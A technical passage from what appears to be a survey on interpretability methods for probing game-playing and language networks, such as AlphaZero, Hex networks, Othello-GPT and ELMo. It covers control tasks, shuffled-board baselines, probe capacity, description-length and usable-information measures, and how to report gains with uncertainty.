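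Short descriptions of the method can hide this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. Read literally, this could mean a separate random label for every example. The pairings of input and label would then not recur in the test set, so memorising them could not raise the test score. Hewitt and Liang state explicitly that they assign random labels to word types, not to individual examples.

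The random control in the AlphaZero study does use a separate label for every example. McGrath and colleagues drew a target for each position from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then trained their usual sparse linear probe to predict it. Let c be the target for a new position and g the probe's prediction. Since c is independent of the position, the expected squared error is

E[(c − g)²] = 1 + E[g²].

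Always predicting 0 gives an expected error of 1, and any other prediction increases it. On a large test set, r² is therefore about −E[g²], so it cannot be above zero on average, however flexible the probe is.

More capacity can even lower the control score. Suppose a probe copies the target of the most similar training position. It fits the training data perfectly, but its predictions on new positions are random numbers with a variance of 1, so its r² there is about −1. Subtracting this control score from an r² of 0.6 on a real concept would give a "selectivity" of 1.6, which would reward the probe for overfitting. An unpenalised linear probe also overfits, but less severely. With 100,000 training positions and 16,384 activations, its expected r² is about 0.16 on the training data and −0.20 on new positions, if the activations are treated as independent normal variables. The penalty in the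 AlphaZero study discourages weights that overfit in this way, which helps explain why McGrath and colleagues found scores of zero everywhere.

The random target helps find mistakes in the evaluation. If a programming error had scored an unpenalised probe on its own training positions, the control's r² would have been 0.16 instead of negative. Exact duplicates with the same target in both the training and test data could also push r² above zero.

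A control with random targets would not reveal that a probe had learned the concept itself. A large neural network probe trained on enough board encodings could learn to detect check in new positions. The same probe would still score zero or less on random targets, because there is no rule to learn. The control also misses the possible leak between positions from the same game, because these positions often have similar concept values but unrelated random targets.

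McGrath and colleagues say that the control ensures their results relate to specific concepts, "rather than simply separability of arbitrary points". But a probe's ability to separate arbitrary points shows up only in its training score, as with Cover's count. McGrath and colleagues report the control's test score, which cannot average above zero whether or not the probe has that ability.

### Shuffled Hex boards

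Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used a different control, which changes the boards but keeps the labels. They studied Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board until one connects their two sides, and pieces are never moved or captured. Their networks came from Jones (2021), who, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style players on boards of different sizes. The main network has eight layers of 512 units and plays on a 9×9 board.

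The concepts are nine patterns that Hex players learn to recognise. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of the cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. The nine also include larger connections, patterns along the edge, two patterns that decide "ladders" (runs of forced moves along an edge), and "dead" and "captured" cells, which are not worth filling.

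Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each concept, about 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. To make a board with the concept, they placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For boards without the concept, they matched the other statistics but scattered the pieces that would have formed the pattern. In these long-term versions, completing the pattern helps but does not win at once. In the short-term versions, they also connected the pattern to the player's edges, so using it wins the game.

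For the control, they applied the same random shuffle of the cells to every board. If it sends c3 to f7, a piece on c3 always ends up on f7. They passed the shuffled boards through the network and trained new linear probes to predict whether the original board contained the concept. Selectivity is the accuracy on normal boards minus the accuracy on shuffled ones.

Selectivity was high for short-term concepts and slightly lower for long-term ones. It was low for the two ladder patterns, which probes could also detect easily on shuffled boards. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is because ladders lie along the edges and so have fewer possible configurations. Probes did worse on dead and captured cells than on the other concepts.

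The short-term versions of concepts were easiest to read from the last layers throughout training, while the long-term versions were easiest to read from the middle layers by the end of training. Networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need information from more of the board and therefore more layers, or that the network may represent them close to the output because they directly determine the next move. These explanations could both be true.

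These scores are probably biased slightly upward, because Lovering and colleagues report selectivity at the layer with the highest test accuracy. With 500 test boards, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so choosing the best of nine probes (one on the input and one on each layer) could add about a point. That matters little where selectivity is large, but it could matter for the ladders.

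### What shuffling controls for

The same placements of a pattern recur across Hex boards, even though whole boards hardly ever repeat. A bridge in one orientation fits on a 9×9 board in at most 64 places. If half of the 2,000 training boards contain a bridge in that orientation, each placement appears about 16 times. The probe could memorise every placement as an arbitrary set of cells, much as a probe can memorise words.

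A probe can still memorise placements when the boards are shuffled. Each placement becomes a different set of cells, usually scattered across the board, but it is the same set every time. A probe that gets its accuracy by memorising should therefore do about as well on shuffled boards, and its selectivity should be near zero. The same goes for a more flexible probe that rebuilds the board from the activations and works out the concept itself, as long as the activations preserve shuffled boards as well as they preserve normal ones. The random targets in the chess study could not detect either kind of probe. So low selectivity for ladders shows only that the probe did not need whatever the network had learned, not that the network failed to learn ladders.

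At the input, the selectivity of a linear probe has to be zero. Write z for the board encoding, w for the probe's weights and P for the rearrangement. If the weights move along with the cells, the weighted sum stays the same:

(Pw)·(Pz) = w·z.

If the shuffle moves c3 to f7, moving a probe's weight of 2 from c3 to f7 leaves its prediction unchanged. The weights keep their sizes, so any L1 or L2 penalty also stays the same. Every linear probe on normal boards therefore has an equally good counterpart on shuffled ones. This is true whether the probe gets 55% or 95% of the boards right, so only raw accuracy at the input, not selectivity, measures how much of a concept a linear probe can read from the input.

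Selectivity in later layers also differs from the gain over the input. Let Aₗ be the accuracy at layer l on normal boards and Sₗ the accuracy on shuffled ones. Since A₀ = S₀,

Aₗ − A₀ = (Aₗ − Sₗ) + (Sₗ − S₀).

The first bracket is the selectivity, and the second is the change in accuracy on shuffled boards from the input to layer l. Suppose a probe on the input scores 80% on both normal and shuffled boards, and a probe on layer 5 scores 90% on normal boards and 70% on shuffled ones. The selectivity is 20 points, of which 10 come from the network making the concept easier to read on normal boards and 10 from making it harder to read on shuffled ones.

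### Learned structure or unfamiliar boards

A trained network might make shuffled boards harder to read for two reasons. It may have learned which cells touch, so that it can recognise a bridge on a normal board but not one whose cells lie far apart. Or its activations may preserve less information about boards unlike those in its training data, in which case selectivity could be positive even for properties unrelated to Hex patterns.

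Jones describes a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer has its own weight for every input, and Lovering and colleagues describe a first layer that multiplies a flattened list of cells by a weight matrix. Neither architecture encodes that c3 and c4 are neighbours, so shuffling the cells has the same effect as rearranging the first layer's weights. In an untrained network those weights are independent random draws from one distribution, so every rearrangement of them is equally likely. Untrained copies therefore have an expected selectivity of zero at every layer, though any one copy may deviate by chance. If trained networks are selective on average, their training must be the reason.

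The result for Hex does not carry over to AlphaZero's chess network, because convolutions treat neighbouring squares differently from distant ones. Even with random weights, a first-layer filter can combine a king with the knight attacking it. After a random shuffle, the two squares would fit inside one 3×3 window only 27% of the time. An untrained chess network could therefore have positive selectivity for knight checks. Researchers who used shuffled boards in chess would have to subtract the selectivity of an untrained copy from that of the trained network.

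Lovering and colleagues found some evidence that the Hex network learned the layout of the board. They compared the first-layer weights for different cells. By the 15th of 20 training checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always true neighbours. The match first improved about halfway through training, around the time the concept probes also improved. A network that has learned the layout can be expected to process real bridges differently from scattered ones.

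But unfamiliarity could still account for part of the selectivity, especially for short-term concepts. Shuffling changes the general appearance of the short-term boards more, because it breaks up the chains that run to their edges, while the long-term boards already consist mostly of random pieces. Short-term concepts had the higher selectivity, which is expected under either explanation.

A short-term concept may also be hard to separate from winning. If the boards without the concept keep their chains and lose only the pattern in the middle, the label nearly matches whether the player has a winning connection. Training directly rewards the network for predicting the winner. A shuffled board usually has no winning connection, so a probe that detects a win instead of a bridge would still be selective. That would also fit with short-term concepts being clearest in the last layers.

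Probing for concepts that do not depend on which cells touch would directly test the effect of unfamiliarity. The simplest is the number of pieces on the board, which shuffling leaves unchanged. Another is whether a given cell is occupied, with results averaged over all 81 cells. Clear selectivity for these concepts in a trained network would mean that its activations preserve less information about shuffled boards in general. If there were none, the selectivity for bridges would be much better evidence that the network had learned the board's layout.

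This check would be even more important in chess than in Hex. Almost any arrangement of the right number of pieces can arise in Hex, as long as nobody has won yet, but a shuffled chess board may have pawns on the first rank or kings next to each other, which AlphaZero never encountered in training.

### Random labels for parts of a position

A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would keep the chess boards unchanged and attach random labels to a feature that recurs across positions. The square of the mover's king seems a natural choice. Each of the 64 squares would get a random "yes" or "no", and each position would take the label of the square that king is on. In nearly all test positions, the king would be on a square it also occupies in some training position.

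A linear probe can solve this task perfectly from the board encoding by putting a weight of 1 on every "yes" square of the king plane and −1 on every "no" square. Its control score would be 100%, and the selectivity for check would be negative, because the probe cannot detect check exactly from the same input. The control would mainly test whether a layer encodes the king's position. A useful control has to depend on the board in the same way as the concept does.

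The control task for material assigns a random value to each of the 608 combinations of a square and a piece other than the king, then labels each position with the sum of the values for its pieces. With plenty of data and no penalty, a linear probe can read both this sum and real material perfectly from the board encoding, so the selectivity at the input is zero. A few hundred training positions would be too few to learn 608 values. If the trained network represents material in a few activations, a probe should still be able to learn material from that many positions, but not the random sum.

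For knight checks, the recurring unit is a pair of squares, one for the king and one for the knight. The knight attacks the king in 336 of the 4,032 possible pairs. The control marks 336 other pairs at random and labels a position "yes" if the mover's king and an enemy knight stand on a marked pair. Convolutions combine nearby squares, which could favour the real task, so the marked pairs can be chosen from the 1,092 that fit inside a 3×3 window. A probe that memorises individual pairs should then do about equally well on both tasks, while a layer that had learned how knights move would help only with real checks.

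A linear probe on AlphaZero's input cannot solve either task exactly. It can solve both on the input of Stockfish's NNUE network, which lists such pairs separately, so selectivity on that input would be zero.

A probe for real knight checks could also use the arrival of an enemy knight, a clue that the control lacks. A knight that gives check has nearly always just moved, and AlphaZero's history planes show the previous positions. Counting a marked pair in the control only when the knight has just moved would remove this difference.

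A control can also shuffle the real labels among positions that share an obvious clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a language model's written reasoning, where the clue is a hidden state's place in the chain, because earlier states are more often successful. One control gives all states at the same place a single random label. The other shuffles the true labels among states at the same place, so a probe can learn only how common success is there. Selectivity against the second control shows whether the probe can distinguish successful states from failed ones at the same place.

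In chess, the shared clue could be the move number or the presence of a queen. In the earlier example, where the label is whether the mover can capture the opponent's queen, a probe reached 70% just by answering "yes" whenever there was an enemy queen. Shuffling the labels among positions with an enemy queen removes all information about attacks, but a probe can still score 70% this way. If a probe on the real labels scores 90%, it is 40 points above guessing but only 20 points above this control, and the presence of the queen alone cannot explain those 20 points.

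The recurring unit can also be a whole game, which would test for the leak that random targets miss. Each game would get one random "yes" or "no" as the label for all its positions. With 100,000 training positions drawn from 100,000 games of similar length, about 63% of test positions would share their game with at least one training position. By Hewitt and Liang's formula, the highest accuracy to expect is 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or about 82%. A probe that scored clearly above 50% would be recognising games, and some of its accuracy on real concepts could come from doing the same.

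*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related control for networks that process sequences of symbols. It keeps the labels of each sequence together and shuffles them between sequences. Across ten shuffles and three training runs of each network, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Real probes reached at least 99.97%. Chess researchers could get the same protection by assigning each whole game to either training or test data. Running the game control under both kinds of split would show how much the split by position had inflated the scores.

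## How probe capacity changes every score

A linear probe cannot detect check exactly from AlphaZero's board encoding, but a probe with one layer of hidden ReLU units can. Take one square for the mover's king and another on the same rank, file or diagonal for an enemy piece. One hidden unit handles this pair by computing

ReLU(king + attacker − blockers − 1).

Here, king is 1 if the mover's king stands on its square, attacker is 1 if the other square holds an enemy piece that moves along that line, and blockers is the number of pieces in between. The unit outputs 1 if that piece gives check and 0 otherwise. There are 1,456 such pairs. Another 64 units, one for each possible king square, cover knights and pawns with

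ReLU(10 × king + attackers − 10),

where attackers is the number of enemy knights and pawns attacking the square, which is never more than ten. The outputs of all 1,520 units add up to the number of pieces giving check, so a threshold of one half is right in every position.

A large enough probe could detect check with 100% accuracy from the board encoding alone, so the same score on a trained layer would not be evidence that training had taught the network anything about check. A weak probe, however, misses concepts that the network stores non-linearly, as linear probes did with black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

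The trained layer, the untrained layer and the board encoding all nearly determine the position, and the position determines every engine-defined concept. If the probe's size and training data keep growing, its scores on all three should approach 1, and the gain from training the network should shrink towards zero. The gain is also zero for a probe with no capacity, because its output can't depend on its input. The gain is largest at an intermediate capacity that depends on how the network stores the concept.

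| Trained network and task | Gain over untrained, simpler probe | Gain over untrained, probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1, part of speech | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
| ELMo layer 1, which word another word depends on | 9.8 points | 6.0 points |
| Othello-GPT, human games, layer 4 | 4.4 points | 16.4 points |
| Othello-GPT, random games, best layer | 7.2 points | 24.5 points |

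In Hewitt and Liang's ELMo results, the stronger probe improved more on the untrained layer than on the trained one, which narrowed the gap between them. In Othello, a stronger probe widened the gap because the linear probes had largely failed to recover the disc colours. The list of moves determines the Othello board, so a large enough probe would close that gap too.

A probe's score on the board encoding is a baseline that a trained layer can beat if the probe is weak, but a ceiling that no layer can exceed if the probe is ideal. Pálsson and Björnsson discuss this ceiling and note that measuring it could take about as much data as training the original network. The amount of data matters because a probe may not find suitable weights even when they exist. On AlphaZero's 7,616 inputs, the first layer of the check detector would have about 11.6 million weights, most of them zero in the solution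 above, and a probe trained on 100,000 positions might well not find that solution.

### A concept that the linear probe lost

Pálsson and Björnsson built a way to check whether information is really present in a network. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, on chess positions. The input had 768 numbers, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. Successive layers reduced these to 32 numbers and expanded them back to 768.

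During training, probes tested the autoencoder's 32-unit layer and its rebuilt board for two concepts: whether White has a queen, and whether a white queen stands on d1. The autoencoder computes the rebuilt board from the 32 units alone, so any information in the rebuilt board must also be in those units.

For both concepts, the linear probe's accuracy on the compressed 32-unit layer levelled off and then fell, while accuracy on the rebuilt board was still rising or had already reached 100%. A small neural probe, with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units, tracked the information in the compressed layer much more closely.

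Such heavy compression inevitably loses some linear readability. Weighted sums of 32 activations plus a constant can vary in at most 33 independent ways, far fewer than the contents of the board can, so the autoencoder has to encode most of the board non-linearly. It rebuilt its input with 99.73% accuracy. If that figure counts single entries, about two entries per position were wrong, which is the number one misplaced piece would produce.

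The result shows that a low linear score does not prove the information is absent. The linear probe's score did correctly reflect that the queen had become harder to extract with a weighted sum. The neural probe succeeded by performing part of the decoder's computation, so its score alone could not show whether the 32 units represented "has a queen" in any convenient form.

Pálsson and Björnsson call the experiment somewhat contrived. Its setup is closer to Stockfish's small network than to AlphaZero, whose layers have more activations than the input and so don't need to compress the board.

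### The case for linear probes and the case for the best probe

Alain and Bengio argued that a deep classifier must produce a final representation that a linear classifier can easily use. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) quotes this as the justification for restricting probes to linear models. McGrath and colleagues prefer sparse linear probes because a complex probe could learn relationships of its own instead of capturing the structure in AlphaZero.

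Saphra and Lopez (2019) object that training rarely aims to make concepts linearly separable, so researchers have little reason to expect that form in the middle of a network. A partial reply is that the next layer also begins with weighted sums, so later layers can use a linearly decodable concept with little extra computation. This holds only roughly in AlphaZero, because a convolution combines values from a 3×3 window, while a linear probe reads the whole board at once.

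In Othello, the success of the non-linear probes was a useful sign that the network contained information about the board. The linear probe with the labels "mine" and "yours" then supported a simpler account of how the network stored it.

Pimentel and colleagues, in their information-theoretic paper, base their case for the most accurate probe on a bound. If H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the activations, and the probe's average log-loss in bits is L, then

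I(C; Z) ≥ H(C) − L.

For a balanced yes/no concept, the entropy H(C) is 1 bit. If a probe's log-loss is 0.2 bits, the layer holds at least 0.8 bits of information about the concept. A better probe can only raise that estimate, so on this view, restricting the probe makes the measurement worse.

Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity for the same reason. The ideal model for Hewitt and Liang's random-label task is a lookup table, so choosing a probe for its selectivity means choosing one that is bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. The control task also gives each word a single label, so it lacks the ambiguity that makes the real task depend on context. But selectivity penalises memorisation by the probe. If the probe learns a word's tag from its own training data, its success is no evidence that the language model knew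 the tag, however important memory is in human language.

In place of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which remove part of the information from a representation. Their gain is

I(C; Z) − I(C; f(Z)),

where f is the control function, and they train the best probe they can on each side. In their experiments f kept only the identity of the word. They then compared BERT, whose representations reflect the whole sentence, with word vectors that ignore context.

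A chess control function could keep only whether the opponent has a queen. In the earlier invented example, the balanced concept was whether the mover could capture that queen, and the opponent also had a queen in 60% of the negative positions. Knowing whether the queen is on the board supplies 0.24 bits about this concept. The full position supplies 1 bit, so the gain is 0.76 bits. Any layer that preserves the board has exactly this gain, whether its weights are trained or random, because the gain is a property of chess rather than of the network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence for language and conclude that future work should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

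Their own measurements support this. For parts of speech, the estimated gain from context was negative in six of eleven languages, although the true gain can never be negative. They had trained 50 neural probes for each estimate and kept the one with the best validation score. They attribute the negative estimates to limited training data, so even with the best of 50 probes, the estimates still partly reflected how easy each representation was to learn from.

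*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that selectivity and gain are closer than this dispute suggests. When both use log-loss, their errors as estimates of information have very similar forms. In English, the rank correlation between accuracy-based selectivity and log-loss gain was only 0.16, but the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion were also weakly correlated, at 0.13 and 0.18. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from whether researchers score the probe by accuracy or log-loss.

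### Counting the bits a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of learning as well as the final accuracy. Suppose Alice knows the positions and their labels, while Bob knows only the positions. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, a guess at 0.5 takes 1 bit, and a confident mistake at 0.1 takes 3.3 bits.

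Bob needs a copy of the probe to decode the message. In the online version of the method, both sides build the same probe from labels that Alice has already sent. For a yes/no concept, this works as follows:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at 1 bit each.
2. Both train the same probe, from the same starting weights, on those labels.
3. Alice uses that probe to send the next block, at a cost equal to the sum of its log-losses.
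4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and Alice sends the next block, until no labels remain.

If pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

t₁ − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(cⱼ | zⱼ),

where the inner sum covers the labels in the block after tᵢ. A representation gets a short code if a probe can learn the concept from it quickly and predict it well.

This example uses invented numbers for the concept "in check" on 32,000 balanced positions. The same kind of neural probe takes as input either a trained layer, an untrained layer or the board encoding.

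| Labels in the block | Log-loss per label: trained | Untrained | Board encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 (no probe yet) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Next 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Next 4,000 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Next 8,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Last 16,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Total bits** | **2,960** | **7,060** | **9,330** |

For the trained layer, the total is 1,000 + 300 + 300 + 320 + 400 + 640 = 2,960 bits. Sending every label without a probe would take 32,000 bits. In the last block the three probes are almost equally good, with accuracies that might differ by only a point or two. The totals still differ by a factor of two or three, because the probe on the trained layer needed far fewer examples. All positions from a game should be in the same block, or the probe could recognise later positions from games it had already seen.

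Voita and Titov compared probe accuracy on ELMo with description length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the representations. On ELMo's word embeddings, their probe reached 93.7% accuracy on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random tags, but the real labels took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, but description length never ranked them as easier than the real labels.

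Their closest match to a concept like check is the task of deciding whether two expressions in a text refer to the same thing, a yes/no question with 207,830 training labels. The table gives the code lengths in thousands of bits, including those for a variational code, whose length directly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights.

| Representation | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
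|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 89.9% | 60 | 57.4 |
| Layer 1, random weights | 90.7% | 65 | 54.5 |
| Layer 1, trained | 92.9% | 51 | 50.3 |
| Layer 2, random weights | 90.4% | 65 | 54.3 |
| Layer 2, trained | 92.2% | 55 | 56.8 |

Voita and Titov's two codes agree for most tasks, as they report, but on this one the results differ for the second layer. The trained weights score better with the online code, while the random weights score slightly better with the variational code. The results also differ on whether random layers improve on the word embeddings. For yes/no chess concepts, it would be sensible to check a small difference with both codes.

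### Does the total depend on when one stops?

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object that description length can rank the same representations differently at different dataset sizes. Their theoretical example compares a copy of the label that contains occasional errors with a string of bits from which a probe can calculate the label exactly, but only after seeing enough examples to learn the rule. The noisy copy has the shorter description length on small datasets, but the bit string has the shorter one on large datasets. When the concept is check, a chess network's layer that tracks general danger to the king might resemble the noisy copy, and the board encoding might resemble the bit string.

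Rankings also flipped in their experiments. With 461 part-of-speech labels, the code for ELMo's word embeddings was about 12% shorter than the code for its first layer. With 474,838 labels, the first layer's code was 43% shorter.

Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a target ε. In the invented example, with a target of 0.1 bits, the totals are 1,200 bits for the trained layer, 4,500 for the untrained layer and 6,450 for the board encoding. More data would not change these totals as long as the losses stay below the target, whereas the ordinary totals would keep growing. If a probe never reaches the target, the method gives only a lower bound, which means there is too little data to draw a conclusion. Whitney and colleagues also suggest a simpler measure, the number of examples a probe needs to reach the target.

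*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets the target to the test loss that the learner actually achieves instead of the best achievable loss, so the measure works for a dataset of any size. With the loss in the last block as the test loss, the three totals in the example become 1,680, 5,140 and 6,770 bits. This measure should be reported with the test loss, because a probe whose loss is the same at the start and end has zero excess, whether it learned nothing or needed no learning.

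Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues raise a different objection. Description length depends on a prior, the assumption about which probe weights are likely before training, so a researcher could choose a prior that favours one kind of probe. The online code needs no explicit prior over weights, and they acknowledge that it can compare different classes of probe. But the architecture, starting weights and training method make some rules easier to learn than others, and Whitney and colleagues note that their measures depend on these choices too.

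### Plotting accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* trains many probes of different complexity on each representation and plots accuracy against complexity, rather than choosing a single probe. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a curve, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how accurate probes on that representation can be over a limited range of complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues advise against reporting the area without the curve.

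They measure complexity partly by how well a probe fits shuffled labels on its own training data. The random targets in the AlphaZero study could not measure this fit, because McGrath and colleagues reported scores on new positions. For linear probes, they also use the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm, which adds up the strengths of the separate directions the matrix uses.

Using simplicity as the only criterion gave absurd results. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes predicted parts of speech better from word identities alone than from BERT's representations, at every level of complexity measured by the nuclear norm. Most words have a usual tag, which a simple probe can learn most easily when each word has its own input. Chess piece planes also have one input for each piece on each square, so a similar comparison for material would probably favour the board encoding over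 any trained layer.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that researchers need harder tasks as well as better measures. When they trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of whole English sentences, BERT's area was 0.57, against 0.40 for word vectors that ignore context and 0.39 for random vectors. In chess, pins and long-range checks are more promising concepts to probe than piece counts because they are harder to recover.

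Usable information keeps the choice of probe but writes it into the definition. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced the measure, which McGrath and colleagues adopted for chess. For a family of probes V, it is

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z),

the best log-loss that the family can achieve without seeing the activations, minus the best it can achieve with them. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, a trained layer can hold more than the board, because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing can make existing information easier to use without creating any. The autoencoder fits the same description. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) observes, a highly non-linear encoding can hold much information in total and little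 in usable form.

The definition of usable information doesn't determine which probe family V to use, and a different V can reverse the ranking of two layers. But stating V makes clear what a claim of "more information" means. The *Bridging* paper also defines the usable information that a representation adds beyond another variable. If that variable is the board encoding, this quantity measures the benefit of a layer to a probe that already has the board as input. For a linear probe that predicts material, that benefit is zero.

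The measure also works on single positions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which can be negative when the probe would have predicted better without its input. On a balanced concept, a probe scores 0.85 bits on a position where it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and −2.3 bits where it gives the right answer 0.1. A researcher could use this to see whether a layer helps the probe detect all checks or only those from nearby pieces.

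### Which limits on capacity worked

Hewitt and Liang tested several ways to make probes more selective without losing much accuracy. The table shows their results for parts of speech on ELMo's first layer, with accuracy first and selectivity second. Dropout here switches off a random 40% of a probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step. The last column shows results with the linear probe's weight matrix limited to rank 10 and the other probes' hidden layers limited to 10 units instead of 1,000.

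| Probe | Default | Dropout | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |

Small hidden layers worked best for neural probes, almost quadrupling selectivity while lowering accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular control at the time, helped linear probes but did not reliably help neural ones. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity. Penalizing the squared weights could work, especially for predicting which word another depends on, but only at the right strength. Cutting the training data helped with parts of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on the dependency task.

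Dropout's failure makes sense because dropout is meant to reduce the difference between training and test scores, and a probe that memorises tags also does well on test sentences, where the same words return. A good test score therefore doesn't show that the probe has little capacity.

The form of the penalty also affects scores. The L1 penalty in the AlphaZero study probably explains why the material difference looked unreadable from the input. A squared penalty, as used in ridge regression, favours layers that repeat a concept across many activations. Suppose one layer holds a concept in a single activation and another holds 64 identical copies. A probe can read the first with one weight of 1 and the second with 64 weights of 1/64. The absolute weights add up to 1 in both cases, but the squared weights add up to 1 for the first layer and 1/64 for the second. A ridge probe may therefore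 score higher on the layer with copies, although both layers hold the same concept in the same linear form. Tuning the penalty separately for each representation on validation data reduces this advantage.

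## Combining the baselines into one claim about a concept

Scores from different representations are comparable only if every probe faces the same concept on the same positions. A researcher can make sure of this by working in a fixed order:

1. Choose the concept, the positions, the kind of probe and the baselines before looking at any scores.
2. Divide whole games, rather than single positions, into training, validation and test sets.
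3. Tune the probe separately for each representation, using the validation games.
4. Score the board encoding, several untrained networks, the control task and the trained network on the same test games.
5. Report the differences between the scores, with their uncertainty over games and networks.

The positions have to stay fixed because a new set can change the baselines as well as the score. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows this with small transformers that estimate an effect from several simulated studies. On noisier data, the r² of a probe for one hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score that any method could reach from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. In both cases, the network captured about four fifths of the possible improvement over what a simple part of the input already predicted, so the lower r² was not evidence that it represented the quantity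 less well. A researcher who moves from ordinary chess games to Chess960 should therefore score the baselines again.

Each target also needs its own baseline. When Cruz probed for the squares of successive moves in chess puzzles, a random network scored notably higher on the first two moves than on later ones.

Splitting by game matters because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly the same. AlphaZero's input contains the last eight board positions, so two inputs one move apart share seven of them. McGrath and colleagues limited this problem when they trained AlphaZero, taking at most about 30 positions from a game on average, but they split their probing data by position. In an Othello experiment, Garg took eight random positions from each of 1,000 games, then used 60% of the games to fit probes, 20% to choose the layer and the type of probe, and 20% for the final test. Even with a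 split by game, chess researchers have to remove duplicate positions.

McGrath and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each probe, but chose from only three values for continuous concepts and two for binary ones. If the best value is the smallest or largest tried, the range may be too narrow. This could affect the results for material difference, where even the smallest penalty may have been too strong. For his linear probes, Garg chose from 21 values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁴.

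### Uncertainty over games and networks

Eight positions from one game tell a researcher less than eight positions from different games. If a test set has m positions per game, and the probe's errors within a game have a correlation of ρ, the variance of its accuracy grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 1,000 games, eight positions per game and an assumed correlation ρ of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, which raises the standard error of a 90% accuracy from 0.34 to 0.59 percentage points. A bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of ρ. The researcher draws whole test games at random with replacement many times, recalculating the gain each time to see how much it varies.

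Networks vary too. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and training data order. Their "Multi-Bootstrap" draws both networks and test examples with replacement. For game data, it should draw whole games instead of single examples, and use the same games for both scores in a comparison.

How to draw the networks depends on the baseline. The board encoding has no random weights, so only the trained networks vary. If the baseline is the step-zero checkpoint of each training run, the researcher should draw it together with the trained network from the same run. Newly initialized random networks don't come from the same runs as the trained networks, so the researcher draws the two groups separately.

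Training many game-playing networks is often too expensive. For this reason, *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on Othello-like games, trained each model only once. With a single trained network, a researcher can still measure the uncertainty from test games and untrained networks, but the claim applies only to that network, not to the training method in general.

Testing many concepts at many layers also produces false positives. With 100 concepts and 20 layers, there are 2,000 gains to test, and about 100 would pass a 5% significance test even if training had no effect. Choosing one layer per concept on the validation games reduces the number of tests to 100, but those tests still need a correction for multiple comparisons.

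### Gain and normalised gain

The gain over a baseline is

gain = s_trained − s_base,

and the normalised gain is

normalised gain = (s_trained − s_base) / (1 − s_base).

The normalised gain is the share of the baseline's errors that the trained network removes. These are squared errors for r² and wrong answers for accuracy. Suppose accuracy on a balanced concept rises from 80% with the baseline to 90% with the trained network. The gain is 0.1 in plain accuracy and 0.2 in the rescaled accuracy that McGrath and colleagues use. The r² computed on the same yes/no answers rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a gain of 0.4. The normalised gain is 0.5 on all three scales, because the trained network removes half of the wrong answers.

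That agreement doesn't extend to graded predictions. If a probe for mobility halves every error, its squared errors fall by three quarters and its normalised gain is 0.75. A probe for check that makes half as many mistakes has a normalised gain of 0.5. These figures don't show that training helped more with mobility.

Both measures are hard to interpret when the baseline is near 1. A concept with a baseline of 0.98 can gain at most 0.02, however much training changed the way the network stores it. The normalised gain hides this limit, but it multiplies any error in the trained score by 1/(1 − s_base), which is 1.8 for a baseline of 0.45 and 50 for a baseline of 0.98. At the higher baseline, a trained score of 0.99 gives a normalised gain of 0.5, and a score of 0.97 gives −0.5.

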